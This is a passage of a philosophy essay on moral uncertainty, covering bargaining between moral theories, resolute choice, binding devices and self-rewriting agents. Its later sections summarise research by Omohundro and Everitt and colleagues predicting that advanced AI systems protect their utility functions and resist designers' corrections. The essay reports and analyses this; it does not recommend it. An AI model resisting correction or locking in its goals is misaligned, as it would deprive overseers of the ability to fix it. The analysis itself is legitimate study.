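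Lloyd answers the objection by changing what the representatives believe. He reads Greaves and Cotton-Barratt as giving every representative the agent's own beliefs about what each action would lead to. Lloyd's representatives share the agent's beliefs except about which theory is true, so each would pay for the infallible oracle's answer.

This works because the oracle is infallible. In Lloyd's example, the agent has 100 units to spend. A unit of X is worth 10 on T1 and −10 on T2, a unit of Z is worth the reverse, and a unit of Y is worth 9 on both. Buying only Y is the compromise worth 900 on each theory. If the oracle is instead right four times in five and endorses T1, the agent's credence in T1 rises to 0.8. Without a contract, T1's representative would then spend 80 units on X and T2's would spend 20 on Z. Under Lloyd's solution, Position Maximin, they agree to buy about 31.6 units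 of X and 68.4 of Y, which is worth about 932 on T1 and 300 on T2.

Each representative is 80 per cent sure of being the one who gets 932, so asking the oracle is worth 0.8 × 932 + 0.2 × 300, or about 805, to each of them. That is less than the 900 they can keep by not asking, so they would refuse the answer even if it were free. They would also refuse a free answer from any other oracle that is right more than 50 but less than 95 per cent of the time. An agent who followed MEC at a one-to-one rate would buy Y after either answer from such an oracle, so a free answer would do her no harm.

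The representatives could avoid the loss by promising in advance to buy Y whatever the oracle said. But Lloyd's rule recalculates contracts using the agent's current credences, so the promise wouldn't last. If they believed it would last, as Lloyd stipulates, they would be indifferent to a free answer from the oracle, and an agent who asked anyway would get the 805.

So the objection still holds in cases like this one, where a good compromise is already available. T1's representative gains only 32 when its share rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but loses 600 when its share falls to 0.2. Bargaining makes the returns to a larger share diminish much faster than a square root function would. If they could vote on it, these representatives would fix their shares at half each permanently, although each is certain that its own theory is true.

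### Which assumptions the models specify

Newberry and Ord tentatively specify both the voting rule that delegates believe is in use and the one that actually decides, but they don't say how delegates forecast new arguments. Their delegates don't know that the option with the most votes wins, but this doesn't settle whether a utilitarian delegate should expect the next argument to favour utilitarianism. Lloyd does specify the forecasts. Plant's sub-agents are certain of their theories but accept the agent's own prediction of where her credences will end up, and this combination leads one of them to oppose studying. Kaczmarek and colleagues specify how representatives value a lottery over who decides, but their account doesn't cover news that will change the representatives' shares.

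None of these models assumes a particular relation between a theory's share and its value. The relation depends on the options, the stakes and the available compromises, so the same parliament could vote to lock in its seats when facing one set of decisions and to let them change when facing another.

The models also differ on whether delegates can vote on the seats. Lloyd's rule ties shares to current credence and gives the representatives no way to change this. Newberry and Ord would have the agent set motions by common sense, and they leave the question of when to repeal policies for further work. In a comment quoted in the LessWrong thread, Bostrom concedes that he and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda. He also wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates but had not fully specified it. Under simple majority rule, this gap matters even if the delegates never fix the seats, because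 a bloc of 55 could demand concessions on other issues in return for not proposing the motion to fix them.

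## Foresight, binding and resolve: four agents in the same case

A parliament that votes to fix its seats can repeal the vote at its next session, and Jenny can make a plan on Monday and drop it on Tuesday. How badly this turns out depends on her rule, whether she foresees dropping the plan, whether she can prevent it, and whether she can keep to a plan by resolve alone.

Jenny has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. Her best plan, worth 9 on both, is to let two people die on Monday instead of killing one, and to fund extinction work on Tuesday instead of supporting homeless people. On Tuesday, though, her bargaining rule recommends tossing a coin over the money. Four versions of Jenny, all with this rule, do as follows:

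| Jenny | Monday | Tuesday | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Lets the two die | Tosses a coin | −0.5 | 9.5 |
| Sophisticated, with no device | Tosses a coin | Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Sophisticated, with a binding device that costs *k* on each theory | Buys the device and lets the two die | Funds extinction work | 9 − *k* | 9 − *k* |
| Resolute | Lets the two die | Funds extinction work | 9 | 9 |

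The naive Jenny expects to get 9 on both theories, so she sees a device that would hold her to the plan as a waste of *k*. If the choice about money came first, she would end up with 9.5 and −0.5 instead, because the loss falls on whichever theory was to benefit on Tuesday. The resolute Jenny also turns the device down, but rightly, since she gets 9 without it. Only the sophisticated Jenny has a reason to buy it, because for her any device with *k* below 9 is better on both theories than two coin tosses.

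So Jenny has reason to bind herself only if she foresees the lapse and doesn't trust herself to resist it. But on Monday the naive and the resolute Jenny make the same plan and expect to keep it, and she may not know which of them she is. Suppose she thinks she has a chance *r* of keeping to the plan without a device. Letting the two die is then worth 9.5*r* − 0.5 on the utilitarian theory, while killing the one, with a coin toss to follow, is worth 0.5. If *r* is above 2/19, or about 0.11, letting the two die is better on both theories, and she can choose it on Monday without a device.

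If *r* is one half, for example, she can expect 4.25 on the utilitarian theory and 9.25 on the common-sense one. She should give up as much as 4.75 for the device on the utilitarian theory, but on the common-sense theory she shouldn't take it even for free. She must be nearly sure to lapse for both theories to support binding.

An agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness at a fixed exchange rate doesn't have this problem. All four versions of her would do the same thing, and none would pay for a device. Even people whose tastes change sometimes avoid it. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give two conditions under which a naive and a sophisticated consumer choose the same spending plan and never revise it.

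### Working backwards

An agent who follows the sophisticated strategy, which Strotz called consistent planning, chooses the best plan that she will carry out. She can find it by backward induction, starting from the last choice and working backwards. Jenny sees that her rule will recommend a coin toss on Tuesday whatever she does on Monday, so she treats each of Monday's options as leading to that toss and arrives at the two tosses in the table.

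The method assumes separability, since it works out Tuesday's choice without regard to what she gave up on Monday. Peter Hammond's 1988 defence of expected utility starts from the same assumption, that an agent should choose in any part of a decision tree as she would if the tree began there. Jaffray (2013) explains in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* that working backwards finds an agent's best plan if her rule is both separable and dynamically consistent, as expected utility is. If her rule is separable but not dynamically consistent, working backwards can lead her to a plan that is worse than another one whatever happens.

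Jaffray's example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent dislikes unknown odds, as many people do. Suppose she values a bet that pays 100 on red at 33.3, but a bet that pays 100 on black, or on yellow, at only 20. She has two options:

- She can take a ticket that pays 1 for certain, plus 100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or tails and the ball is yellow. The coin makes the chance of winning exactly one third, so she values the ticket at 34.3.
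- She can see the coin first and then choose between the bet on red and a bet that pays 2 for certain, plus 100 on black after heads or on yellow after tails.

If she saw the coin first and always took the bet on black or yellow, she would get 1 more than the ticket pays in every case. But once the coin has landed heads, the odds on black are unknown again, so that bet is worth only 22 to her and she would choose red. Because she foresees this, she takes the ticket. The problem in Jenny's two coin tosses can therefore arise outside bargaining. Any agent who correctly predicts her own lapses but can't prevent them may have to settle for a plan she can see is worse.

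### Cooperation between Monday and Tuesday

Jaffray treats a person's successive selves as players in a game. Their choice is sophisticated if each self acts alone, and resolute if they cooperate by any arrangement. Cooperation should be easier for them than for strangers, because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

The least demanding kind of cooperation Jaffray considers requires each self to refuse any step that belongs only to dominated plans. This protects an agent from money pumps and from paying to avoid information, but she can still end up with a dominated plan. Something similar happens to Jenny if we count a plan as dominated when another is better on both theories. The only such plan among her four is to kill the one and support the homeless people, so if she killed the one on Monday, she would have to fund the extinction work on Tuesday,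 for (10, −10). On Monday she then chooses between that and (−0.5, 9.5). Under her rule she tosses a coin, which is worth (4.75, −0.25), still far below 9 on both theories.

To get the full 9, Tuesday's self has to fund the extinction work and give up the coin toss it would otherwise choose. Jaffray suggests that each self might accept a course slightly worse, by its own standard, than the best it could do alone. Whether Jenny's sacrifice is slight depends on how we measure it. Giving up the coin toss loses only half a unit on the common-sense theory. But her rule uses the Nash product on Tuesday, and by that measure funding the extinction work for certain scores zero, because the common-sense theory gains nothing over the worst remaining outcome.

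Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, holds that the later self has its own reason to cooperate. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, an agent must be able to defend a plan both when she makes it and when she carries it out. She can do so because planning saves resources she values at both times. For Jenny, the saving is *k*. On Tuesday she can reflect that if she were the kind of agent who needed a device, she would have paid *k* or ended up with two coin tosses, and done worse on both theories. She could do better on the common-sense theory only by being trusted on Monday and then lapsing.

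Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues for a similar view with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about the neighbour, so once his own crops are in, helping would only make him worse off. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help him, so they both harvest alone. The first farmer would gain by sincerely assuring the neighbour that he will help, but he can't do that if he believes he will have no good reason to help.

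Gauthier's remedy is to judge ways of deliberating by how well an agent's life goes when she uses them, including the opportunities they open up. An act is rational if a good way of deliberating recommends it, even if another act would benefit her more at the time. The farmer should therefore help, so he can sincerely give his assurance. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) connects resolute choice with Gauthier's earlier claim that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility.

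Gauthier adds that a rational agent can commit herself only if she expects that keeping the commitment will leave her better off than if she had made none. Jenny's plan meets this condition on both theories, since it gives her 9 instead of 0. But for the agent with a patient and an impatient theory, only the patient theory favours her plan to wait, so she can't use Gauthier's argument to decide whether to keep it.

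On Machina's view, Jenny can keep the plan without resolve. On Tuesday she still counts the options she passed up on Monday, so the disagreement point stays the same and her rule recommends funding the extinction work. She violates separability, but has no contrary preference to overcome. An observer who saw only her choices couldn't tell her from the resolute Jenny.

### Why act on a plan that now looks worse?

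Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests the resolute view. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Whether she gets the money is settled before she has to drink. Gauthier thinks she should form the intention and then drink. Many philosophers count this against the theory, because drinking gets her nothing but a day's illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) notes that philosophers widely agree that rational people should resist ordinary temptations, but that there is no such agreement that they should drink the toxin.

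Gauthier replies with a version of the case that involves binding. Suppose the agent could convince the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth that would deliver the toxin in the morning. Most people would think this worth a million dollars. But she could get the same money without the uncomfortable night by deciding to drink, so Gauthier thinks that must be rational too. A critic can accept that this ability would be useful and still deny that she has any reason to drink once the money is in her account. Gauthier answers that the critic's theory requires a rational agent to get around her own rationality, and that we should prefer a theory that doesn't.

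Jenny is in a better position than the toxin drinker. Drinking the toxin does no one any good, while funding the extinction work is 19 units better than supporting the homeless people, according to a theory in which Jenny has half her credence. To keep the plan, she has to go against what her rule recommends on Tuesday, but she still has a substantial moral reason to fund the work.

Regret might offer another reason to keep a plan. Michael Bratman, who disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin, thinks that a planner should consider how she will see things when the plan is complete. In the essay collection *Practical Rationality and Preference*, Finkelstein argues that someone may resist a temptation because she will regret giving in, even if she had no earlier plan. That gives the hotel guest a reason not to watch the film, since he would be sorry in the morning. The argument doesn't help Jenny,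 because if she tosses the coin on Tuesday, she has reason for regret on the utilitarian theory but not on the common-sense one, where the toss is worth 9.5 and the plan only 9.

### Plans that take account of evidence

Gustafsson has two further objections. He considers a resolute version of My Favourite Theory as a way out of Case Two, where a paper will support one of two theories, and says that it would require the agent to ignore the moral evidence in the paper. The objection succeeds against that version, because an agent who adopts the best plan according to T1, for example, still follows T1 after learning that T2 is more likely.

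It doesn't succeed against resolute choice in general, because a plan can specify what to do after each piece of evidence. Alice's plan for her £20 made what she bought depend on how the lecture changed her credence, so she can keep to it and still make full use of the evidence.

We can see how this works for Jenny by giving her something to read on Monday night. Suppose an argument will move her credence in one of the theories to 0.9, and it is equally likely to favour either. After letting the two die, she could fund the extinction work whatever she reads, or she could do so only if the argument favours the utilitarian theory and otherwise support the homeless people. The theory-conditional expectations are:

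| Plan | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction work whatever she reads | 9 | 9 |
| Follow the argument, if it moves her credence to 0.9 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| Follow the argument, if it moves her credence to 0.98 | 8.62 | 9.98 |

With the disagreement point at −10 on both theories, the Nash products are 361, about 340 and about 372. So under Monday's bargain, she disregards the weaker argument and follows the stronger one. She follows an argument only if it can move her credence above 0.95. Someone who maximised expected choiceworthiness at a one-to-one rate would switch at the same point, because the money decision is worth 19 units on the utilitarian theory and 1 on the common-sense theory.

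A resolute Jenny who reads the weaker argument and still funds the extinction work therefore hasn't ignored it. She already took it into account when she made her plan, and judged that it wasn't strong enough, given the stakes. She refuses to use it a second time by bargaining again over what is left.

This answer covers only evidence that she could foresee. If the argument introduces a third theory she had never considered, her plan has no instructions for it. Gauthier allows that an agent may reasonably change her mind if her situation differs significantly from what she expected, or if her values change. The exception is sensible, but someone who wants to abandon a plan can usually find something about the situation that she didn't expect, so resolve works only if the agent is honest about what she foresaw.

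### Why should Monday decide?

Gustafsson's other objection is that resolute choice evaluates plans from one privileged point in time, and he sees no reason why an expectation calculated then should matter later. Strotz had already raised a similar worry. He imagines a family of brothers who share the yearly income from an estate. The oldest decides how to divide it, and each year he dies and the next oldest takes over. The brother in charge could set up an irrevocable trust, or he could be especially generous to his favourites while he still can. Strotz doubts that an outsider could say whose wishes should count, and he thinks the same is true of the stages of one person's life.

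Jaffray and McClennen can reply that resolute choice could be a compromise among all the agent's successive selves, which each can defend in its own time, rather than obedience to the first. In Jenny's case, Monday is also special because it is the last time when both theories still have something to offer in a trade. On Tuesday she can see that the trade was better than not trading on both theories, and that one side of it has yet to be carried out.

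But this works only if it is clear which choices the trade covers. When we added a third choice on Wednesday, the bargain required Jenny to kill someone on Monday whom she would otherwise have spared. A resolute agent would keep to whichever plan she made, but the theory of resolute choice doesn't specify how many choices to include or when to start counting. I think the objection stands, at least against bargaining rules. An agent with a fixed exchange rate avoids it, because she ranks the same plan best at every date.

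### What binding costs

Jenny might be able to bind herself with little sacrifice. She could promise a friend that she will give something up if she supports the homeless people on Tuesday. If this loss would be greater than 1 unit on the common-sense theory, funding the extinction work becomes better on both theories, so she funds it and never has to give anything up. A penalty only has to change what one theory recommends, so she may sacrifice far less to set up a binding device than the 9 units it is worth.

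The larger losses from binding come from giving up options. Strotz was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often, and explained this by their uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities. People will also give things up to keep their options open. Suppose Jenny loses 1 unit by using a binding device, which also has a 5 per cent chance of shutting her out of something worth 200 units on both theories. Her expected loss is then 11 units, and she would do better with two coin tosses. A device that she could undo would avoid this loss, but on Tuesday she would have the same reason to undo it as to abandon the plan.

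A device also covers only the situations its maker thought of. If Jenny's forfeit applies to gifts to the homeless charity, it won't stop her from spending the money on a third cause on Tuesday. If it applies to everything except the extinction work, she will owe it even if she withdraws because she learns that the project is a fraud. She can write exceptions into the agreement, just as she can write branches into a plan, but only for events she can describe beforehand. When something else happens, a resolute agent can ask whether the reasons for her plan still hold, whereas a forfeit applies as written.

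Binding also lets an earlier self overrule a later one. Schelling opens his lecture with a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down and cauterise his leg while he begs them to stop, and nobody doubts that the sailors are right to continue. With people who are half asleep or drunk, we also side with the earlier self that asked for help, because the later one can't fully appreciate what is at stake. Jenny, however, is as alert and well informed on Tuesday as she was on Monday, and has the same credences. Her Monday self can claim only that the plan is better on both theories than what would have happened without it.

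Schelling warns that people who think about self-command aren't impartial. He writes only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no say. Likewise, Monday's Jenny chooses the device. Strotz suggests that people are good judges of how to divide spending between future dates as long as none of those dates is close. This is a good reason to let the earlier self decide about money and temptation, but a weaker one in ethics, where the later self may have heard more arguments, and a device that ignores them would give control to the self that knows less. Still, later regret doesn't show that binding was a mistake. Strotz points out that people should expect to regret a commitment for a time, since otherwise they wouldn't have needed it.

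### Resolve and rewriting

Jenny could also bind herself by changing her own rule. The naive Jenny sees nothing to fix. The sophisticated Jenny should treat rewriting as one more device, and on both theories she should accept it if she loses less than 9 units by it and would lose no less with any other device. The resolute Jenny doesn't need to rewrite her rule because she already keeps her plans. An agent who follows Machina doesn't need to either, because her preferences on Tuesday agree with her plan.

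Derek Parfit and Gauthier disagree about whether rewriting oneself to get a better outcome means making oneself irrational. In an example of Parfit's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer work and the robber's best course is to leave. Taking the drug is rational, though what the man does under its influence is not. Gauthier imagines an objector who says the same about the farmer. It would be rational for the farmer to convince himself, falsely, that he has reason to return the neighbour's help. Gauthier replies that the objector would have the farmer deliberate in the way Gauthier already considers rational. Both sides would have the farmer help, and they disagree only about whether helping is rational.

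Bratman's more recent work brings resolve even closer to rewriting. He suggests that when rationality requires someone to keep to a plan against her current preferences, it may also put pressure on her to change those preferences.

Whether a rewritten Jenny would act differently from a resolute one depends on what she rewrites. Suppose she makes herself fund the extinction work whatever happens, or replaces her bargaining rule with maximising expected choiceworthiness at a one-to-one rate. The three agents then compare as follows:

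| Jenny | Both choices, no news | Both choices, and a foreseen argument raises her credence in the common-sense theory to 0.98 | The choice about money alone, with no earlier plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute, with her bargaining rule | Lets the two die, funds extinction work | Lets the two die, supports homeless people | Tosses a coin |
| Rewritten to fund extinction work | Lets the two die, funds extinction work | Lets the two die, funds extinction work | Funds extinction work |
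| Rewritten to maximise expected choiceworthiness | Lets the two die, funds extinction work | Lets the two die, supports homeless people | Funds extinction work |

All three carry out the original plan. The Jenny who fixed her act in advance can't respond to the argument, however strong it is. The Jenny who changed her rule responds to it just as the resolute Jenny does. But although she only meant to repair one lapse, she now weighs her theories differently everywhere, so she also acts differently in choices that were never part of the plan.

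The agents also differ in how they would treat a chance to reconsider. Odysseus, tied to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens, begged his crew to release him. The resolute Jenny feels some of the same temptation on Tuesday, because her rule still recommends the coin toss, and she may give in. A Jenny who has replaced her rule is not tempted and would turn down an offer to change it back, since by her new rule the old one gives worse advice. She is therefore more reliable than the resolute Jenny, but probably less likely to notice if the new rule is a mistake.

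## What an agent that can rewrite itself would become

Once Jenny has replaced her bargaining rule with fixed exchange rates, she turns down any offer to change back. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) makes a similar prediction about sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He argues that a system that pursues goals will tend to study and improve itself unless its designers counteract this. He expects it to clarify its goals, express them as a utility function (which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is), and try to protect that function from change.

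A talk on the paper, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), explains why an agent with conflicting goals ends up with a single utility function. A program meant to play both chess and checkers has to choose between them, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other. An agent with two moral theories is in the same position, and its weights would include exchange rates between the theories. If Omohundro is right, an agent with an inconsistent rule would end up with fixed weights and protect them from change. Whether it would keep learning about ethics depends on exactly what it fixes.

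### When an agent keeps its goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can replace its utility function, or its whole way of choosing, at any step. How the agent uses this ability depends on how it values the future.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it does best by adopting a function that gives every outcome the highest score. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 forever, and then no longer has any reason to play chess. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present function but predicts its behaviour as if changing itself would have no effect. It is indifferent to changing itself, so it may do so by accident and perform badly as a result. A "realistic"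 agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts what its modified self would do. It doesn't type the chess command, because it would win fewer games afterwards.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will choose actions as good as the original policy's, judged by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown that an agent would not change its utility function or discount rate, assuming that it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption.

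The agent in the theorem adds up utilities discounted at a constant rate, so it is dynamically consistent from the start, but Jenny is not. On Monday she can predict that, unless she changes, she will toss two coins, which gains 10 over the disagreement point on each theory, for a Nash product of 100. If she rewrites herself to keep to the plan, she gains 19 on each, and the product is 361. So the foresight that leads a consistent agent to keep its rule gives Jenny a reason to replace hers. Once she has a consistent rule, the theorem applies to her and she will keep it.

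She also has to judge the change by her present rule. Otherwise a hedonistic Jenny would adopt whichever moral theory her later conduct would best satisfy, perhaps one that permits everything.

### Every undominated plan has weights

Jenny can rewrite herself in many ways, but the good ones all have her follow a plan that maximises some weighted sum of the theories' values. If an agent can hold lotteries over plans, this is true of any plan that no other plan beats on every theory. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves this for a machine that serves two parties. A short proof for any number of theories follows.

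Write each plan as a list of its values on the theories, such as (9, 9). A lottery between two plans has an expected value on each theory that lies between theirs, so the achievable lists form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let $x$ be the list of a plan that no other beats on every theory, and let $B$ be the set of all lists, achievable or not, that would beat it on every theory. $B$ is also convex and has no point in common with the achievable set. A standard theorem in geometry states that a line, or a plane in higher dimensions, can separate two such sets. There are therefore weights $w_i$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that

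$$\sum_i w_i y_i \le c \le \sum_i w_i b_i$$

for every achievable list $y$ and every list $b$ in $B$.

No weight can be negative, because $B$ contains lists with arbitrarily high values on any one theory, and a negative weight would make the sum on the right less than $c$ for some of them. $B$ also contains lists as close to $x$ as we like, so the weighted sum for $x$ must be at least $c$. But $x$ is achievable, so its sum is also at most $c$. Its sum therefore equals $c$, and no achievable plan has a higher sum.

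Conversely, if all the weights are positive, any plan that does better than the highest-sum plan on one theory does worse on another. If a theory has zero weight, the highest-sum plan may be needlessly bad on that theory.

MEC recommends Jenny's plan, worth (9, 9), at exchange rates between 1/19 and 19. If the common-sense theory has a lower weight than this, killing the one and funding the extinction work does better, and if it has a higher weight, letting the two die and supporting homeless people does better. If Jenny adopted any exchange rate in this range, she would carry out the plan without a binding device.

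The theorem is less useful when the best achievable lists lie on a straight line. James, who has credence 0.6 in the theory that favours poverty relief, wants to give $60 of his $100 to poverty relief and $40 to animals. If each theory values every dollar to its own cause equally, only one weight ratio makes this split optimal, and at that ratio every other split is equally good. At any other ratio he should give everything to one cause. No weights single out the compromise, so an agent who wanted it would have to add a tie-breaking rule. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the line becomes a curve. This works, but the small change, not the original theories, then singles out the 60–40 split.

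### Weights that follow the evidence

So far the plans contain no news. Suppose that Jenny will hear an argument before she chooses, and write $n$ for the choice she reaches after a particular piece of news. As before, $\pi(n)$ is what her plan prescribes there, and $v_i$ gives the value of an outcome on theory $T_i$. If she values plans by their theory-conditional expectations, the weighted sum is

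$$\sum_i w_i \sum_n P(n \mid T_i)\, v_i(\pi(n)) = \sum_n \sum_i \big[w_i\, P(n \mid T_i)\big]\, v_i(\pi(n)).$$

The plan therefore prescribes, at each choice, the option with the highest sum using the weights in square brackets, which are the original weights $w_i$ multiplied by the probability of the news given each theory. If we write $w_i$ as her starting credence $p_i$ times a fixed rate $r_i$, then $p_i\,P(n \mid T_i)$ is proportional to the credence that Bayes' rule gives the theory after the news. So she maximises expected choiceworthiness with up-to-date credences and constant exchange rates, as in Hänni and Popper's result. The consistency proof for MEC showed that this rule leads to undominated plans, and the present argument shows the converse, that any undominated plan follows the rule.

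If she instead values plans by their pooled expectations, the chance of the news is the same on every theory, and the weighted sum becomes

$$\sum_n P(n) \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\pi(n)).$$

The weights now stay the same whatever she learns. New facts, such as whether the extinction project is a fraud, will still change the values of her options, but no moral argument will ever change how much a theory counts.

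We can see the difference in Jenny's decision about the money. Suppose she starts with equal weights, and an argument on Monday night will settle which theory is true. In theory-conditional terms, following the argument is worth 9 on the utilitarian theory and 10 on the common-sense one. Funding the extinction work regardless is worth 9 on both, so it is no better on the first theory and worse on the second. In pooled terms, following the argument is worth −0.5 and 9.5, because there is an even chance that she will support the homeless people. Her Nash product is then about 185 for following the argument and 361 for ignoring it, so she would rewrite herself to ignore it, even though it would settle which theory is true.

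The case of Heloise's box is a reason to prefer the theory-conditional method. But an agent might not use that method when it decides how to rewrite itself. If Lloyd is right that every theory's representative in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model shares the agent's beliefs, an agent that followed their model would use the pooled method.

### A machine with two owners

Critch studied AI systems that serve several people or countries, and there too each party's weight depends on how well its beliefs predict what the machine observes. If the parties share beliefs, the result reduces to Harsanyi's theorem, an argument for maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities.

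Fixed weights would rule out the bet on the colour that both Alice and Bob want from the robot dividing their cake. If Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always halves the cake. If her share is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if her share is lower, Bob always does.

Critch explains the result with an imaginary coin. Before anything happens, the coin determines both how the world works and whose utility function is the right one to pursue. The machine never sees the coin but makes inferences about it from its observations. Critch calls the coin a fiction, since it links facts to values only because one person holds both. He adds that someone who acted this way might feel, as the weights shifted, that they were finding the answer to a moral question.

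The fiction fits moral uncertainty better than it fits two owners, because an agent with moral doubts does think that one of several theories may be true, and treats arguments and intuitions as evidence about which one is.

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), built a small agent of this kind. It moves around a grid on behalf of two owners. The first wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds, and the second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five fails. In a world where every move succeeds, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight successes in a row it turned towards goal 1, because the second owner would have given such a run a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. In a world where moves can fail, the agent's first move failed. The first owner had thought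 this impossible, so that owner's weight immediately fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing owner would expect at each step, because an owner who foresees a loss may want to end the arrangement. The second owner's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. An agent with moral doubts can abandon its arrangement at a similar point, as Jenny does on Tuesday. The agent on the grid could not rewrite itself, so the experiment tests how such weights behave, not whether an agent would adopt them.

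### Three end states

Jenny could fix a single theory, a mixture of theories, or only the exchange rates between them. The table shows what each version of her would do with the money on Tuesday, assuming that the common-sense theory was slightly ahead when she fixed a single theory, and that the other two versions start with equal weights and a one-to-one exchange rate.

| What she fixes | No news | An argument gives the common-sense theory a credence of 0.98 | An argument gives the utilitarian theory a credence of 0.98 |
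|---|---|---|---|
| One theory | Supports homeless people | Supports homeless people | Supports homeless people |
| A mixture | Funds extinction work | Funds extinction work | Funds extinction work |
| Exchange rates | Funds extinction work | Supports homeless people | Funds extinction work |

An agent that follows My Favourite Theory will tend to commit itself permanently to one theory. Its favourite theory governs the decision to rewrite, and by that theory's standard, a later change of favourite can only make its conduct worse. Everitt and colleagues warn more generally that an agent that learns values by letting its utility function change, and is realistic about the future, will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A credence of 51 per cent in a theory on the day the agent gains the ability to rewrite itself would be enough to make that theory permanent. A parliament under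 simple majority rule would do the same when its largest bloc voted to fix the seats.

An agent that bargains or averages between theories ends up with a fixed mixture of them if it uses pooled expectations. But if the theories discount the future at different rates, the most patient one gains influence over time even though the weights stay fixed, and the agent eventually acts almost as if it had committed to that theory alone.

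If the same agent uses theory-conditional expectations and gives every theory some weight, it ends with fixed exchange rates and credences that still respond to arguments. An agent that already maximised expected choiceworthiness at a fixed rate is in this state and needs no rewriting. Such an agent protects its goals, as Omohundro predicted, but these consist of its starting credences, its exchange rates, and its view of what each theory predicts, so it still changes its mind about ethics. By Good's theorem, it never expects to do worse by hearing a free argument, so it has no reason to remove its ability to respond to one. The warning from Everitt and colleagues doesn't apply to it, because its utility function already covers what to do after each argument and never has to change.

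Fixing a mixture and fixing only the rates are equivalent if each argument is equally probable under every theory. But then arguments are not evidence for one theory over another, so they shouldn't change the agent's credences.

Even an agent with live credences can only choose among the theories it started with. A theory it had never thought of has a weight of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any probability. The agent would also refuse an edit that added the theory, because by its current weights, letting another theory affect its choices can only lower the total. It could reserve some credence for unknown theories, but it would have to decide beforehand what they predict and what their units are worth. The same difficulty arises if a listed theory gives zero probability to something that then happens, as the first owner's beliefs did on the grid. Everitt and colleagues note that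 a realistic agent will also resist its designers if they got its utility function wrong and try to correct it. So if Jenny suspected that her list was incomplete, she would have reason to prefer a change she could undo, although she might then undo it for bad reasons.

### Weights fitted to the choices she foresaw

The weighted-sum theorem guarantees that some weights fit a good plan, but those weights may lead to bad choices in cases the plan doesn't cover. Suppose Jenny unexpectedly has to choose on Thursday whether to kill one person to save eleven. By the figures used so far, killing is better by 10 units on the utilitarian theory and worse by 19 on the common-sense one. If she has fixed the rate at one to one, she refuses. If she has made one common-sense unit worth a tenth of a utilitarian unit, she kills, because 10 is more than 1.9. Both rates fit her plan for Monday and Tuesday,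 so when she rewrote herself she had no reason to choose one over the other.

Her bargaining rule could choose for her, since it maximises the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. At the best plan, no small step towards another achievable plan can raise this sum. If $u_i$ is the best plan's value on theory $i$, $d_i$ the disagreement value and $y_i$ the other plan's value, then

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{u_i - d_i}\,(y_i - u_i) \le 0.$$

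The best plan therefore maximises a weighted sum, with each theory weighted by its credence divided by its gain. For Monday and Tuesday, both gains are 19 and both credences are one half, so the two theories get equal weight.

This also explains why adding Wednesday's choice made the bargain recommend a killing on Monday. With Wednesday included, Moral Marketplace Theory gives gains of 5 on the utilitarian theory and 189.5 on the common-sense one. A common-sense unit is then worth 5/189.5, or about 1/38, of a utilitarian one, and killing the one becomes better when that value falls below 1/19.

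Suppose Jenny rewrites herself on Sunday and fixes the rate that her bargain implies. She will refuse to kill on Thursday if she looks ahead only as far as Tuesday, but she will kill if she looks ahead to Wednesday, even though Wednesday's choice has nothing to do with Thursday's. Before the rewrite, a bargain over too few or too many choices affected only those choices, but afterwards its effect on the rate is permanent.

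She might try to limit the damage by fixing separate rates for separate parts of her life, but this leads back to dominated plans. Where her rate is one to one, she refuses an option that gains 10 on the utilitarian theory and loses 19 on the common-sense one. Where it is 1/38, she accepts an option that gains 1 and loses 30. Accepting the first option and refusing the second would have been better by 9 units on the utilitarian theory and 11 on the common-sense one. An agent that noticed this would have reason to merge the two rates. This is probably the best argument for Omohundro's claim as it applies to moral theories, because each repair gives the agent a reason for the next, until only one set of rates is left.

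### Does a consistent agent need weights?

An agent might avoid dominated plans without weighing its theories. Suppose Jenny prefers one plan to another only if it is at least as good on both theories and better on one. Otherwise she has no preference, and slightly improving either plan doesn't give her one. Her preferences are incomplete, so the expected utility theorem, which assumes that an agent can rank any two options, doesn't apply to her.

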